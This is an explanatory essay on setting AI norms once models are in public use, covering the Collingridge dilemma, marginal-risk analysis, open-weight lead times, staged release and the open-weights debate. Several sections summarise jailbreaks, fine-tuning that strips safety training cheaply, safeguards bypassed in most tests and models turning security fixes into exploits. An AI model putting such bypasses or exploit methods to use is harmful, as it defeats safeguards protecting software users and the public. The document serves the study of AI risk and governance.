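# Setting norms for AI development and release when the technology is already in public use

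## What a norm is, and what changes once AI is in public use

Norms for artificial intelligence (AI) are shared expectations about how people should build, supply and use AI systems. They cover, for example, which tests a company should run on a new system before offering it to customers, and which requests a chatbot should refuse. Much of the technology is already in public use, although most proposals for governing AI assume that people can settle these expectations before release. ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI, has about 1.2 billion weekly users, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026), and anyone with suitable hardware can download other capable systems and run them in private. New norms must therefore fit around existing habits, products and businesses.

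### Norms, laws, standards and promises

Political scientists usually define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, the definition Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) adopt in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*. A norm differs from a habit because people approve when others keep it and disapprove when they don't. People who break a norm also tend to justify themselves, and their justifications are evidence that the norm exists. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of US officials, who kept explaining why they needed land mines in South Korea, which they would not have had to do if there were no norm against mines.

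Similarly, developers of frontier AI models, meaning models at or near the highest general capability of their time, customarily publish an account of the safety tests they ran. When Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 without one, critics objected. Google responded that the release was experimental, and by offering that excuse it acknowledged that it was expected to publish such an account.

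A law is a rule that a state makes and can enforce with penalties. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, companies that break the ban on certain kinds of social scoring face fines. A technical standard is an agreed specification for making, measuring or labelling something, and it binds nobody until a law, contract or customer requires it. The C2PA standard, for example, sets out how to attach a signed record of origin to an image or video, including an AI-generated one. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to hold back any model whose severe risks they could not bring below limits set in advance.

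The same expectation can take several of these forms, one after another or all at once. But a law or promise can also exist without much of a norm, as when a company obeys a law that few people in the industry think is right, or signs a promise that nobody expects it to keep.

### How a model reaches the public

An AI model consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training and that determine how the model responds. Release means making a model available, in any form, to people outside the organisation that built it. Under hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's computers and users send requests over the internet, so the provider can monitor what users do, change the model or withdraw it. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the weights. Developers can also choose an option between these two, such as admitting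 only vetted customers.

A safeguard is a measure that stops or limits harmful use. The developer may train the model to refuse certain requests, put a filter in front of it, or watch accounts for signs of abuse. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, for example by presenting a forbidden request as fiction. How much a jailbreak matters depends on how the model is released. If the model is hosted, a provider that learns of a jailbreak can try to block it for every user at once. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model hardly needs a jailbreak, because they can leave out the filter and retrain the model until it stops refusing.

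### The Collingridge dilemma

The standard account of why it is hard to set rules late comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He argued that while a technology is new enough to control, people know too little about its harmful effects to justify controlling it. By the time they can see the effects, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

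The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into social and economic life. More diligent research would therefore not fully remove the lack of early knowledge, and public use is a source of the knowledge that a good rule needs. For example, a laboratory can test whether a chatbot will answer a dangerous question, but it can't easily find out what happens when hundreds of millions of people ask the chatbot for advice every week.

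Collingridge argued that late control is costly and slow, a weaker claim than the one often attributed to him, that it is close to hopeless. Much of his work concerned how to reduce the cost. He called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its "control cost", and he advised societies to prefer technologies for which it is low. He also wanted them to keep several technical options open to avoid depending on one, and to favour choices where people can discover an error quickly and survive it with little loss. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers constantly cite the dilemma but neglect this part of his work. Collingridge also wanted scrutiny to continue after a technology had become established, and he accepted that this might sometimes mean reversing deep commitments.

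Some critics said Collingridge separated technology from society too sharply and divided early decisions from late ones too simply. This criticism applies especially well to AI, because developers release a new model every few months. A chatbot with a billion users is an established product, while the model that will run it next year may still be in training, and nobody knows what effects it will have. A company can therefore face both halves of the dilemma at once. Genus and Stirling add that Collingridge never said how to determine who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people could gain any influence over it.

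### What holds AI in place

Collingridge called a technology entrenched when people depended on it so much that it was hard to change. In AI, the most visible part of this is the number of users. CTV News reported that ChatGPT, released in November 2022, passed a billion active users in July 2026. By December it had more than 100 million paying subscribers, including those on business plans. Faisal calculates that this is roughly one in twelve weekly users. The user and subscriber counts are OpenAI's own and cover only its service, so they are weak evidence of how many people use AI altogether.

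A headcount also doesn't show how much anyone would miss the service. *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) provides a better sign, from OpenAI's study of people on individual plans. Six months after signing up, they sent about 50% more messages a day than in their first month and had tried about twice as many kinds of task. Friar, writing for the company, does not say whether the average includes people who had stopped using ChatGPT, and leaving them out would inflate it.

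Businesses find it harder than individuals to change models, because they build products and routines around a particular one. Friar puts OpenAI's business customers at 2.5 million. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI reported that business customers supplied over 40% of its revenue and that other companies' software was passing more than 15 billion tokens (fragments of text, often shorter than a word) a minute through its models. When a provider alters a model's behaviour, some of that software may stop working as intended, and its owners have to find out why.

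Friar presents it as an advantage that revenue from growing AI use pays for more computing capacity and better models, which attract more use. Collingridge was more critical of a similar cycle in energy planning, which he called the hedging circle. Planners built power stations to meet generous forecasts of demand, consumers adjusted to the plentiful supply, and the resulting demand seemed to prove the forecasts right. The comparison is imperfect because people may simply find AI useful, but in both cases investing now makes it more expensive to restrict the technology later.

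Copies of a model's weights entrench AI in a different way, because they keep working without subscribers or any continuing service from the developer. Once thousands of people have the weights, the model stays available even if the developer changes its mind or goes bankrupt.

Competition between AI companies has mixed effects. OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and was about seven months late, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). CTV News, citing American media, mentions stronger competition. People who can switch to another chatbot depend less on any one of them, which makes it easier to withdraw a single faulty product. But switching also makes it harder for one company to keep to a restriction alone, since customers who dislike it can leave. Collingridge also thought that competition dulls critical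 judgement once every competitor is trying to perfect the same technology instead of exploring alternatives.

### How norms spread

Entrenchment explains why a norm is harder to establish late than early, but not how norms take hold. The most useful account of that here is the three-stage life cycle that Finnemore and Sikkink drew from the history of women's suffrage and the laws of war.

In the first stage, emergence, a few committed people try to persuade others that an accepted practice is wrong. Finnemore and Sikkink call them norm entrepreneurs. One was Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker at the battle of Solferino in 1859, who afterwards campaigned for armies to treat the wounded and their medics as neutral. He had to win over commanders who regarded captured medical staff as spoils of war. Norm entrepreneurs need an organisation to work through, and usually the backing of some governments.

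In the second stage, the cascade, governments adopt the norm largely because others have done so. They want to look legitimate, to belong and to be well thought of, and the early adopters press the rest with praise, censure and sometimes sanctions. In the last stage, internalisation, the norm becomes so ordinary that hardly anyone argues about it, as with women's right to vote today. Professional training and habit keep it going.

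A norm reaches a tipping point between emergence and cascade, when a critical mass of states has adopted it. Finnemore and Sikkink found that this rarely happens before about a third of all states have done so. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to reach twenty states, roughly a third of those that then existed. About forty-eight more adopted it in the next twenty years, including some that faced no domestic pressure. The ban on anti-personnel mines spread much faster. Sixty states supported it by May 1997, and by Finnemore and Sikkink's count, 124 had joined the treaty that December.

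The one-third figure comes from looking back at norms that succeeded, so it shouldn't be used as a forecast. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that scholars had no theory of why norms tip and couldn't predict when one would. Many norms never do. The temperance movement, for example, failed even though it shared many of its organisers with the suffrage movement.

The figure also fits AI badly because it counts states. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and a third of them might be two firms. The idea that some participants are critical, meaning that the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them, applies better to AI. France and Britain, which both produced land mines, mattered more to the ban than a country that had never made or used any. The United States refused to join, but the cascade went ahead. Whether an AI norm could survive a similar refusal depends on its purpose.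 A norm of publishing safety tests would still inform the public about other developers' models if one developer declined to take part. But an agreement to withhold the weights of a dangerous model would fail if even one developer published them, because the model would then be available worldwide.

New norms also have to displace old ones. Finnemore and Sikkink stress that campaigners always enter a field where people already hold other ideas of proper conduct, and public use strengthens some of those ideas. Customers expect a feature they pay for to still be there next month. Many programmers regard sharing software as a virtue, and open-weight release benefits from that tradition. A reformer now has to argue that a familiar practice is wrong, which is harder than proposing a rule where none existed.

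### What remains open to decision

Some decisions about AI remain open even though the technology is already in public use, because "AI" covers systems at different stages of release. A norm may concern weights that people have already downloaded, a hosted model in service, or a stronger model that its developer has not yet released. OpenAI has been in all three positions. It published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it runs ChatGPT, and in September 2026 Friar reported that one of the company's internal models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics.

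Developers and regulators have the least control over a model once people have downloaded its weights. Nobody can recall the copies, and the developer cannot see who is using them or fix their faults. An order to withdraw the model would stop only those who had not yet obtained it. Websites that distribute the file can still remove it, and companies that rent out computing power can refuse to run it for customers, though these steps would deter casual users far more than determined ones. Courts can still punish fraud and attacks, regardless of the tool used. Hospitals, banks and software makers can strengthen their defences against what the model makes possible, and the developer can choose not to release the weights of its next model.

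A hosted model already in service is much easier to control, and the purely technical part of what Collingridge calls the control cost is often low. The provider can tighten a filter, close an account, remove a feature or switch off the whole model, sometimes within hours. Most of the burden falls on the people who rely on the model, so a norm for this situation has to cover notice, replacements and exceptions as well as safety. The provider still can't take back answers the model has already given, or undo the training of other models on its output.

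Before a company releases a stronger model, it can still decide almost everything about the release, including whether to go ahead, in what form, to whom and after which tests. Norms can also cover how the company trains the model, how staff use it internally and how well the weights are guarded against theft. But nobody has yet seen the public use this model, which is the other half of the dilemma. Experience with earlier models helps, but it may mislead where the new model can do something they could not. The time to decide is also limited, because open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by a matter of months.

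## Finding out what a new rule can still change

Withholding an AI model prevents harm only if people cannot easily do the same damage without it. A chatbot that refuses to give out information found in any library protects hardly anyone. But if one model can break into a hospital's network unaided and no other tool can, restricting access to it may matter a great deal. Researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. Those tools now include many AI models, so anyone proposing a rule has to find out which capabilities are already publicly available and how soon others will be.

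### Estimating the added risk

The best-known method comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024). Some of the paper's twenty-five authors worked for organisations that publish or host open-weight models, such as Meta and Hugging Face. The method has six steps, adapted from threat modelling in computer security. Kapoor and colleagues tried it on AI that finds security holes in software and on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, and got very different results.

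The analyst first names the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources. "Cyberattacks" is too broad, because writing malicious software and finding security flaws in other people's software need separate analyses.

The next step is to describe the risk that would exist without open-weight models. Attackers had for years automated the search for security holes with tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program malformed input until something breaks. People had also been faking sexual images since the early days of Photoshop, and one Telegram bot had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women.

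Then the analyst lists the existing defences. Software makers protect their systems in layers, so that a single flaw does not expose everything, and they pay outsiders to report bugs. The defences against fake images were more limited and relied mostly on social media platforms to take them down.

The analyst then estimates the added risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case of attackers successfully using an open-weight model to automate the search for security holes, but they found clear harm from fake images. Users could adapt an open-weight model to depict a particular person, and once someone shared the adapted version, people with no technical skill could use it. However, a hosted model isn't automatically safer, because jailbreaks get past its safeguards and its provider may be unable to tell an attacker looking for holes from an engineer checking a product.

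The fifth step is to assess how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. Software makers can search their own code for flaws with the same models attackers use, and they know that code better. Image models already ran on phones and laptops, so nobody could stop them from spreading. Authorities could still go after people who distributed versions tailored to make sexual images, and platforms could still remove the images. A norm against releasing more image models would therefore have changed little, but a norm against hosting the tailored versions could have changed more.

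Finally, the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions. In early 2024, for example, Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open-weight models added little to the risk from automated searches for security holes. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that improvements in models would not upset the balance between attack and defence.

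That conclusion lasted about two years. In April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, limited Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders because it could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that by September GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had strong abilities of the same kind. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Fasano and colleagues wrote for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but outside researchers have also found the model dangerous. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested it on security fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but had not yet delivered to users. With about $1,000 worth of computing, GLM-5.3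 used the fixes to find the flaws and built an attack that could read any file on the computer of someone who merely opened a web page.

A finding of low marginal risk therefore needs a date and a list of the developments that would overturn it. It also needs a real comparison with existing tools and hosted models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends one for every open-weight release, but adds that most evaluations still don't make the comparison systematically. Kapoor and colleagues found a similar problem in 2024, when six of the seven misuse studies they examined left out part of the marginal risk analysis. They concluded that none of the six could show by itself that open release had increased the risk, though they did not say the studies were wrong.

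Even a complete analysis doesn't settle whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't weigh the risks of release against the benefits, and that it covers only threats people have already identified. The second limitation matters most for frontier models. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* opposes holding open models back, but accepts that a frontier model may have unfamiliar risks and that an open one may be impossible to withdraw once people discover those risks.

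### How far open-weight models trail

A rule can control who uses a capability while only restricted models have it. The length of this period, in months, is the lead time. Control weakens once anyone can download an equivalent model, often with few working safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI.

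The most recent general estimate is that open-weight models trail closed ones by about three months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that keeps scores comparable over time. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew daily after that because no better open-weight model appeared.

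The 93-day figure is the age of the best downloadable capability on a particular date. The 64-day figure is closer to a lead time, since it measures how long people waited for an open-weight model as good as Fable 5.1. The waits in Raschka's other examples range from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to 175 days for Amazon's Ergo.

Open-weight models seem to be further behind in cybersecurity than they are in general. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI uses to combine many tests into a single scale, their lag has averaged four months since January 2026. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag at six to seven months on a cybersecurity version of the index. GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models with 160 points, which falls between the scores that Mantell and Stewart (2026) give in *The Epoch Brief* for two OpenAI models,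 157 for GPT-5.4, released in March, and 162 for GPT-5.5, released in April. They caution that some scores rest on only a few tests.

When Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, the first closed models to beat its score on Epoch AI's index had been out for only about four months. In October, Claude Mythos Preview was still ahead at 165 points, and no open-weight model had quite caught up with it. Fasano and colleagues nevertheless treat the head start that Anthropic gave defenders in April as over.

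The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests in July 2026. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months before it. On simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack alone, it matched a closed model released nearly seven months before it. AISI trusts the network result less because it tested fewer networks than short tasks. The lag seems to have narrowed since 2025, when AISI measured gaps of six to ten months. But AISI warns that this doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

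Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a general lag of about 4.4 months between open and closed models, based on the length of task each can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's. All these estimates count from a model's release, and Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

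### How much of the lead time a rule uses

Suppose a regulator requires a 30-day review before a company may release a new model. The review takes up about 15% of a 6.5-month lead time, the middle of Barry's range for cybersecurity, or a third of a three-month lead time. If the rule instead limits the model to vetted users for nine months and the lead time is 6.5 months, anyone can download an equivalent during the last 2.5 months of the restriction. In that period, the rule restricts only the providers that comply.

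| Lead time | Share used by a 30-day review | Months of a nine-month restriction left when it ends |
|---|---|---|
| 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro at release) | 47% | 6.9 |
| 3 months (Raschka's December figure) | 33% | 6 |
| 4 months (GLM-5.3 at release, cybersecurity) | 25% | 5 |
| 6.5 months (Barry's October range, cybersecurity) | 15% | 2.5 |

The calculation assumes that nobody puts the model to good use during the review. If defenders already have access, they can use the 30 days to prepare. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview in this way and found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues.

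The table also assumes that delaying a release doesn't slow open-weight developers. If they learn partly by training on the answers of released models, the delay slows them too, and the review's downside is smaller than the table suggests.

The next lead time may differ from the last. A single unexpected release can end it, and building a model of a given quality keeps getting cheaper. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate that the efficiency of language models doubles about every eight months, so more groups can afford to train one. The lead time would also end early if someone stole the weights or a rival offered an equivalent hosted model without restrictions.

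Lastly, the calculation assumes that equal scores mean equal danger. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cybersecurity tests, so a rule about biological weapons would need its own measurement.

A restriction can still be useful after the lead time has run out. It keeps a capability away from casual users who would not bother to run an open-weight model. Some harms also have little to do with what determined attackers can download. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that accidents, such as bad health advice, probably increase with the number of users. If a chatbot with a billion users gives better advice about medicines, people benefit even if many worse chatbots are available. The end of the lead time mainly weakens rules meant to keep a dangerous capability from people who are looking for it.

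### When every release is judged against the last

The main objection to judging models by marginal risk is that many small increases can add up to a large one that nobody approved. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect. Suppose reviewers accept any model that adds less than 10% to the risk from the models already available, and each new model adds 5%. Every model passes, but after fifteen releases the risk has more than doubled.

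The objection is strongest for open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them after release, and each one becomes part of the baseline for judging the next. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore rejects comparing a developer's current open-weight release with its previous ones, calling this "a slippery slope".

Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, for example, OpenAI concluded that they did not pose substantially greater danger than existing models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* grants that this may seem sensible but objects that the standard was "a moving target" and that OpenAI applied it without outside oversight. Within weeks, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. Williams and colleagues found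 that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks refer to competitors' models when they assess risk, and some of those frameworks allow weaker safeguards after a rival's release.

One response is to keep the baseline fixed. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, contrast a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a post-AI baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. They found that developers were inconsistent about which baseline they used, and they want every developer to state its choice. With a fixed baseline, the reviewer of the fifteenth model in the example would see a risk 108% above the starting point.

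But a fixed baseline would also count against a model that adds nothing to what anyone can already download, and withholding that model would achieve little. It makes sense to report both comparisons. The post-AI comparison helps decide whether to release this model, and the pre-AI comparison shows how much risk has built up and whether society needs better defences. But the pre-AI comparison will get harder to make, because it needs a control group that works without AI, and people used to its help may do worse without it than people did in 2023.

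Another reply is a cumulative limit, under which regulators add up the risk from successive releases and allow no more once the total reaches a ceiling. They would have to measure each increase as an absolute amount, because equal percentage increases can mean very different amounts of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A ceiling also requires a common unit. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) converts companies' thresholds for cyber risk into additional expected harm per year, but it uses assumed numbers to illustrate the method, so regulators couldn't yet base a real limit on them. Regulators would also have to divide the allowance among companies, or the first few could use it up.

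European transport regulators have a stricter rule, known by its French initials as GAMAB, that a new transport system must introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares this rule with practice in AI. The rule's baseline also moves, but only towards greater safety. It would work less well for AI because people can still download old open-weight models after a new one is released, whereas a new train usually replaces an old one. Williams and colleagues add that people could combine two models with different strengths to do more harm than either would allow alone.

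Marginal risk is still worth using despite these limits. Williams and colleagues consider it a sensible measure in general. They also consider it easier to estimate than absolute risk, because the worst outcomes are rare and little evidence shows how likely they are.

### What tests of the model alone miss

Both comparisons depend on knowing what a model can do, and tests before release can miss much of it. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (2026), Goemans, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI describe several ways people can get more out of a model without improving the model itself.

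The simplest way to get more from an open-weight model is to spend more computing power on each answer, so that the model reasons for longer or makes many attempts. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. This can shorten the lead time, because an attacker may not have to wait for a better open-weight model. AISI estimates that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so the same money buys about seventy runs with the weaker model. The extra runs help if the model succeeds occasionally, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

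People can also build better software around a model. This scaffolding gives the model tools, tracks its progress and may divide a job among several copies. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A developer can test some scaffolds before release, but not all the ones that millions of users will invent afterwards, and those that work spread freely.

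Some users have resources that the developer's testers lack. For example, a government could combine a model with classified data on weapons or undisclosed software flaws. Goemans and colleagues admit that outsiders can hardly estimate how much this would add.

The use of AI by very many people and businesses at once has effects that no test of a single copy can show. If thousands of services run on the same model, they share its faults and may fail together. AI agents trading in the same financial market could react to one another and turn a small error into a large one.

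A test result is therefore closer to a minimum estimate of what a model can do, based on the tools and budget the testers had. AISI says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. Goemans and colleagues still want developers to test models before release, and accept that the underlying model may remain the main limit on what people can do. But they suggest asking what someone with given resources could get the model to do in a given time, and continuing to monitor its use after release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* similarly recommends agreeing in advance which changes would trigger a new evaluation.

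## Choosing how a new model is released

Tests before release can miss much of what people later get a model to do, so a developer should expect to discover some of its mistakes afterwards. Whether it can correct them depends largely on how it released the model. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged release options on a scale from fully closed to fully open, based on systems announced between 2018 and 2022. More open systems are easier for outsiders to study, but their developers can do less about misuse.

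### From closed to open

Staged release is a schedule for moving along the scale, though Solaiman counts it as a level of its own. Developers can also limit either a hosted model or a download to vetted users, which is called trusted access. In practice, developers have five main options.

| Option | What the developer can see | What the developer can change | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
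| Internal use | Everything its staff do with the model, if it keeps records | Everything | The whole model |
| Trusted access, hosted | Who the users are and what they ask | The model, its safeguards and each user's limits | Any user's access |
| Hosted access for the public | Requests and patterns of use, though not always who is behind an account | The model, its safeguards and general limits | Accounts, features or the whole model |
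| Downloadable weights | Little beyond download counts and public reports | Only its own later versions | Nothing that people have copied |
| Full openness | Little beyond download counts and public reports | Only its own later versions | Nothing, including the training data and code |

A developer that keeps a model internal has the most control over it but learns the least about the model's effects. Outsiders may not know the model exists, and if they do, they see only what the company shows them. Solaiman notes that some announcements of image generators showed only animals or human silhouettes, so outsiders couldn't judge how the systems depicted people.

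Trusted access lets a developer give a model to selected outsiders whose identities it knows. Anthropic chose this approach for Claude Mythos Preview, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Vetted users can still share a password or a screen, but if the model is hosted, the provider can close the account. Restricting who can download a model is much less reliable, because once a single user passes on the file, the developer can't regain control of it. Leaks can also disrupt a planned release. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, planning to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

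Hosted access covers chat windows and application programming interfaces (APIs), through which other companies' software sends requests. Some APIs also allow fine-tuning, or training the model further on the customer's examples. Researchers have used fine-tuning to remove the protections from GPT-4, one of OpenAI's closed models. The provider can watch for such attempts and revoke access. In an emergency, it can withdraw the model from everyone, as happened when Claude Fable 5 was recalled in 2026.

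A developer that releases a model's weights for download loses these powers, although not everyone who can download the model can run it. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer, so most people who want to use it have to rent servers or find a company that hosts it.

A fully open release also includes the training data and code. The BigScience project, a community of more than 1,000 researchers, released its language model BLOOM this way in 2022. Researchers can then trace a fault to the data that caused it, but anyone with enough computing power can rebuild the model and put back whatever the developer left out.

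Solaiman found that language models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be open, while large companies kept most of the powerful ones closed. That has changed a lot. Kimi K3, for example, is a powerful model that was released openly.

Companies have rarely explained how they choose between these options. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) called these decisions ad hoc and opaque. Meta's chief executive, for example, had said the company would not open-source a model if a change in its abilities made doing so irresponsible, but Meta had not explained how it would decide. Kembery and Reed want each company to test a model separately under each kind of access, because fine-tuning may bring out abilities that do not appear in a chat window. They also want the company to assess the skills and resources of each group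 of users, and to commit in advance to conditions for granting or withdrawing access. When the evidence is unclear, they suggest running the model for a sustained period on a closely monitored API before doing anything irreversible.

### The staged release of GPT-2

The best-known attempt to release a model gradually began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs. OpenAI withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. AI researchers were used to sharing their software freely. Shevlane, in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, describes how they uploaded models with their papers so that others could check the results, and how these models circulated around the world with a kind of "diplomatic immunity", treated as scientific objects rather than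 hazardous machines.

OpenAI published the smallest of four versions immediately, two larger ones in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. It used the nine months to study possible misuse with outside partners. Critics accused the company of exaggerating the danger for publicity and complained that academics could not check claims about the model without access to it. Supporters thought the field needed to practice holding models back before it built truly dangerous ones.

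Shevlane, who interviewed 42 members of the AI research community about GPT-2 and two later cases, argues that staged release depends on coordination. OpenAI could not delay the technology by itself. An undergraduate trained his own version of GPT-2 but decided not to publish it after discussing it with OpenAI and others. Two recent Brown University graduates used free computing credits from Google to train a copy of the full-size model, and published it in August, more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

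The episode showed that a leading developer could depart from the custom of immediate publication and use the time for research, but not that the delay prevented any harm. OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but one would expect that whether the caution had worked or the model had never been very dangerous. Research on the smaller versions could also reveal only part of what the largest would do.

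Staged publication did not become the norm either. In 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, only through an API, and Solaiman found that closed and limited releases of language models became more common after GPT-2. Shevlane describes the wider effort to change how researchers share their work as slow, with minor successes and resistance from both researchers and their institutions. A nine-month schedule would be even harder to keep now, because open-weight models generally trail closed ones by about three months.

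### The case for open weights

By July 2026, Kimi K3 had come close to the best American models. Around 20 July, reports appeared that some US officials were considering restrictions that would stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, according to PPC Land, a trade publication. Microsoft responded on 24 July with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 25 signatories that day, including Nvidia and Palantir, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune, and more than 270 by 3 August.

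The letter never mentions China or the reported ban. It asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to give startups and researchers more computing power. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to prevent limits the government might impose in the name of safety.

Much of the letter is about competition. A business can adapt an open-weight model to a routine job and pay for a frontier model only when the work needs one. Many firms can host and modify the same weights, which pushes down prices and makes it harder for any one provider to lock customers in.

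Customers also gain control over their data. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send patients' records to an AI company. Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source web software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* that organisations should not have to depend on a few providers whose infrastructure they cannot inspect.

The signatories also say that openness can make AI safer, because many more people can examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. They point out that closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. Safety research supports part of this argument, because independent researchers must be able to retrain a model's weights to test how easily someone could remove its safeguards that way.

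Another concern is how much power a few companies would hold. The signatories warn that if everyone relied on a few closed models, those models would be single points of failure. Solaiman argues more broadly that the few companies able to build powerful systems also decide how those systems behave. Most of these companies are in Western countries but supply the whole world, so they may impose their own cultural values on people who had no say.

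Many of the signatories have a commercial interest in open weights. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the servers. The commercial interest is less obvious for Google and OpenAI, which joined even though they offer mostly closed models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes.

### The case against

Anthropic did not sign. In its reply of 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied ever having advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He objects to releasing dangerous ones, which nobody can withdraw and which are very hard to monitor or safeguard. The signatories concede most of this, including that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse.

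Toh and Jain (2026) go further in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* and argue that developers should never make frontier weights publicly downloadable. They cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200. Other researchers did the same to open-weight models with about a hundred examples. A safety test therefore applies only to the version the developer tested. Other people may fine-tune the model, merge it with another or build it into an autonomous agent, then upload the result for someone else to modify, and no one has to test these versions.

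Some of the damage is accidental. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for harmless purposes, and the change often didn't show up in standard tests. Licences offer little protection. Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's models even though its terms prohibited military use.

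A model's safeguards are sometimes weak even before anyone tries to remove them. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent the model from attempting offensive cyber operations when the American and British governments' AI testers evaluated it.

The main disagreement is over whether attackers or defenders gain more from wide access. The signatories say defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Amodei thinks wide access is at least as likely to favour attackers, and gives biology as an example. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. Defenders are better placed in cybersecurity, where a fix takes much less time, though the experiment with Firefox and GLM-5.3 showed that attackers can still get in before users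 install the fix.

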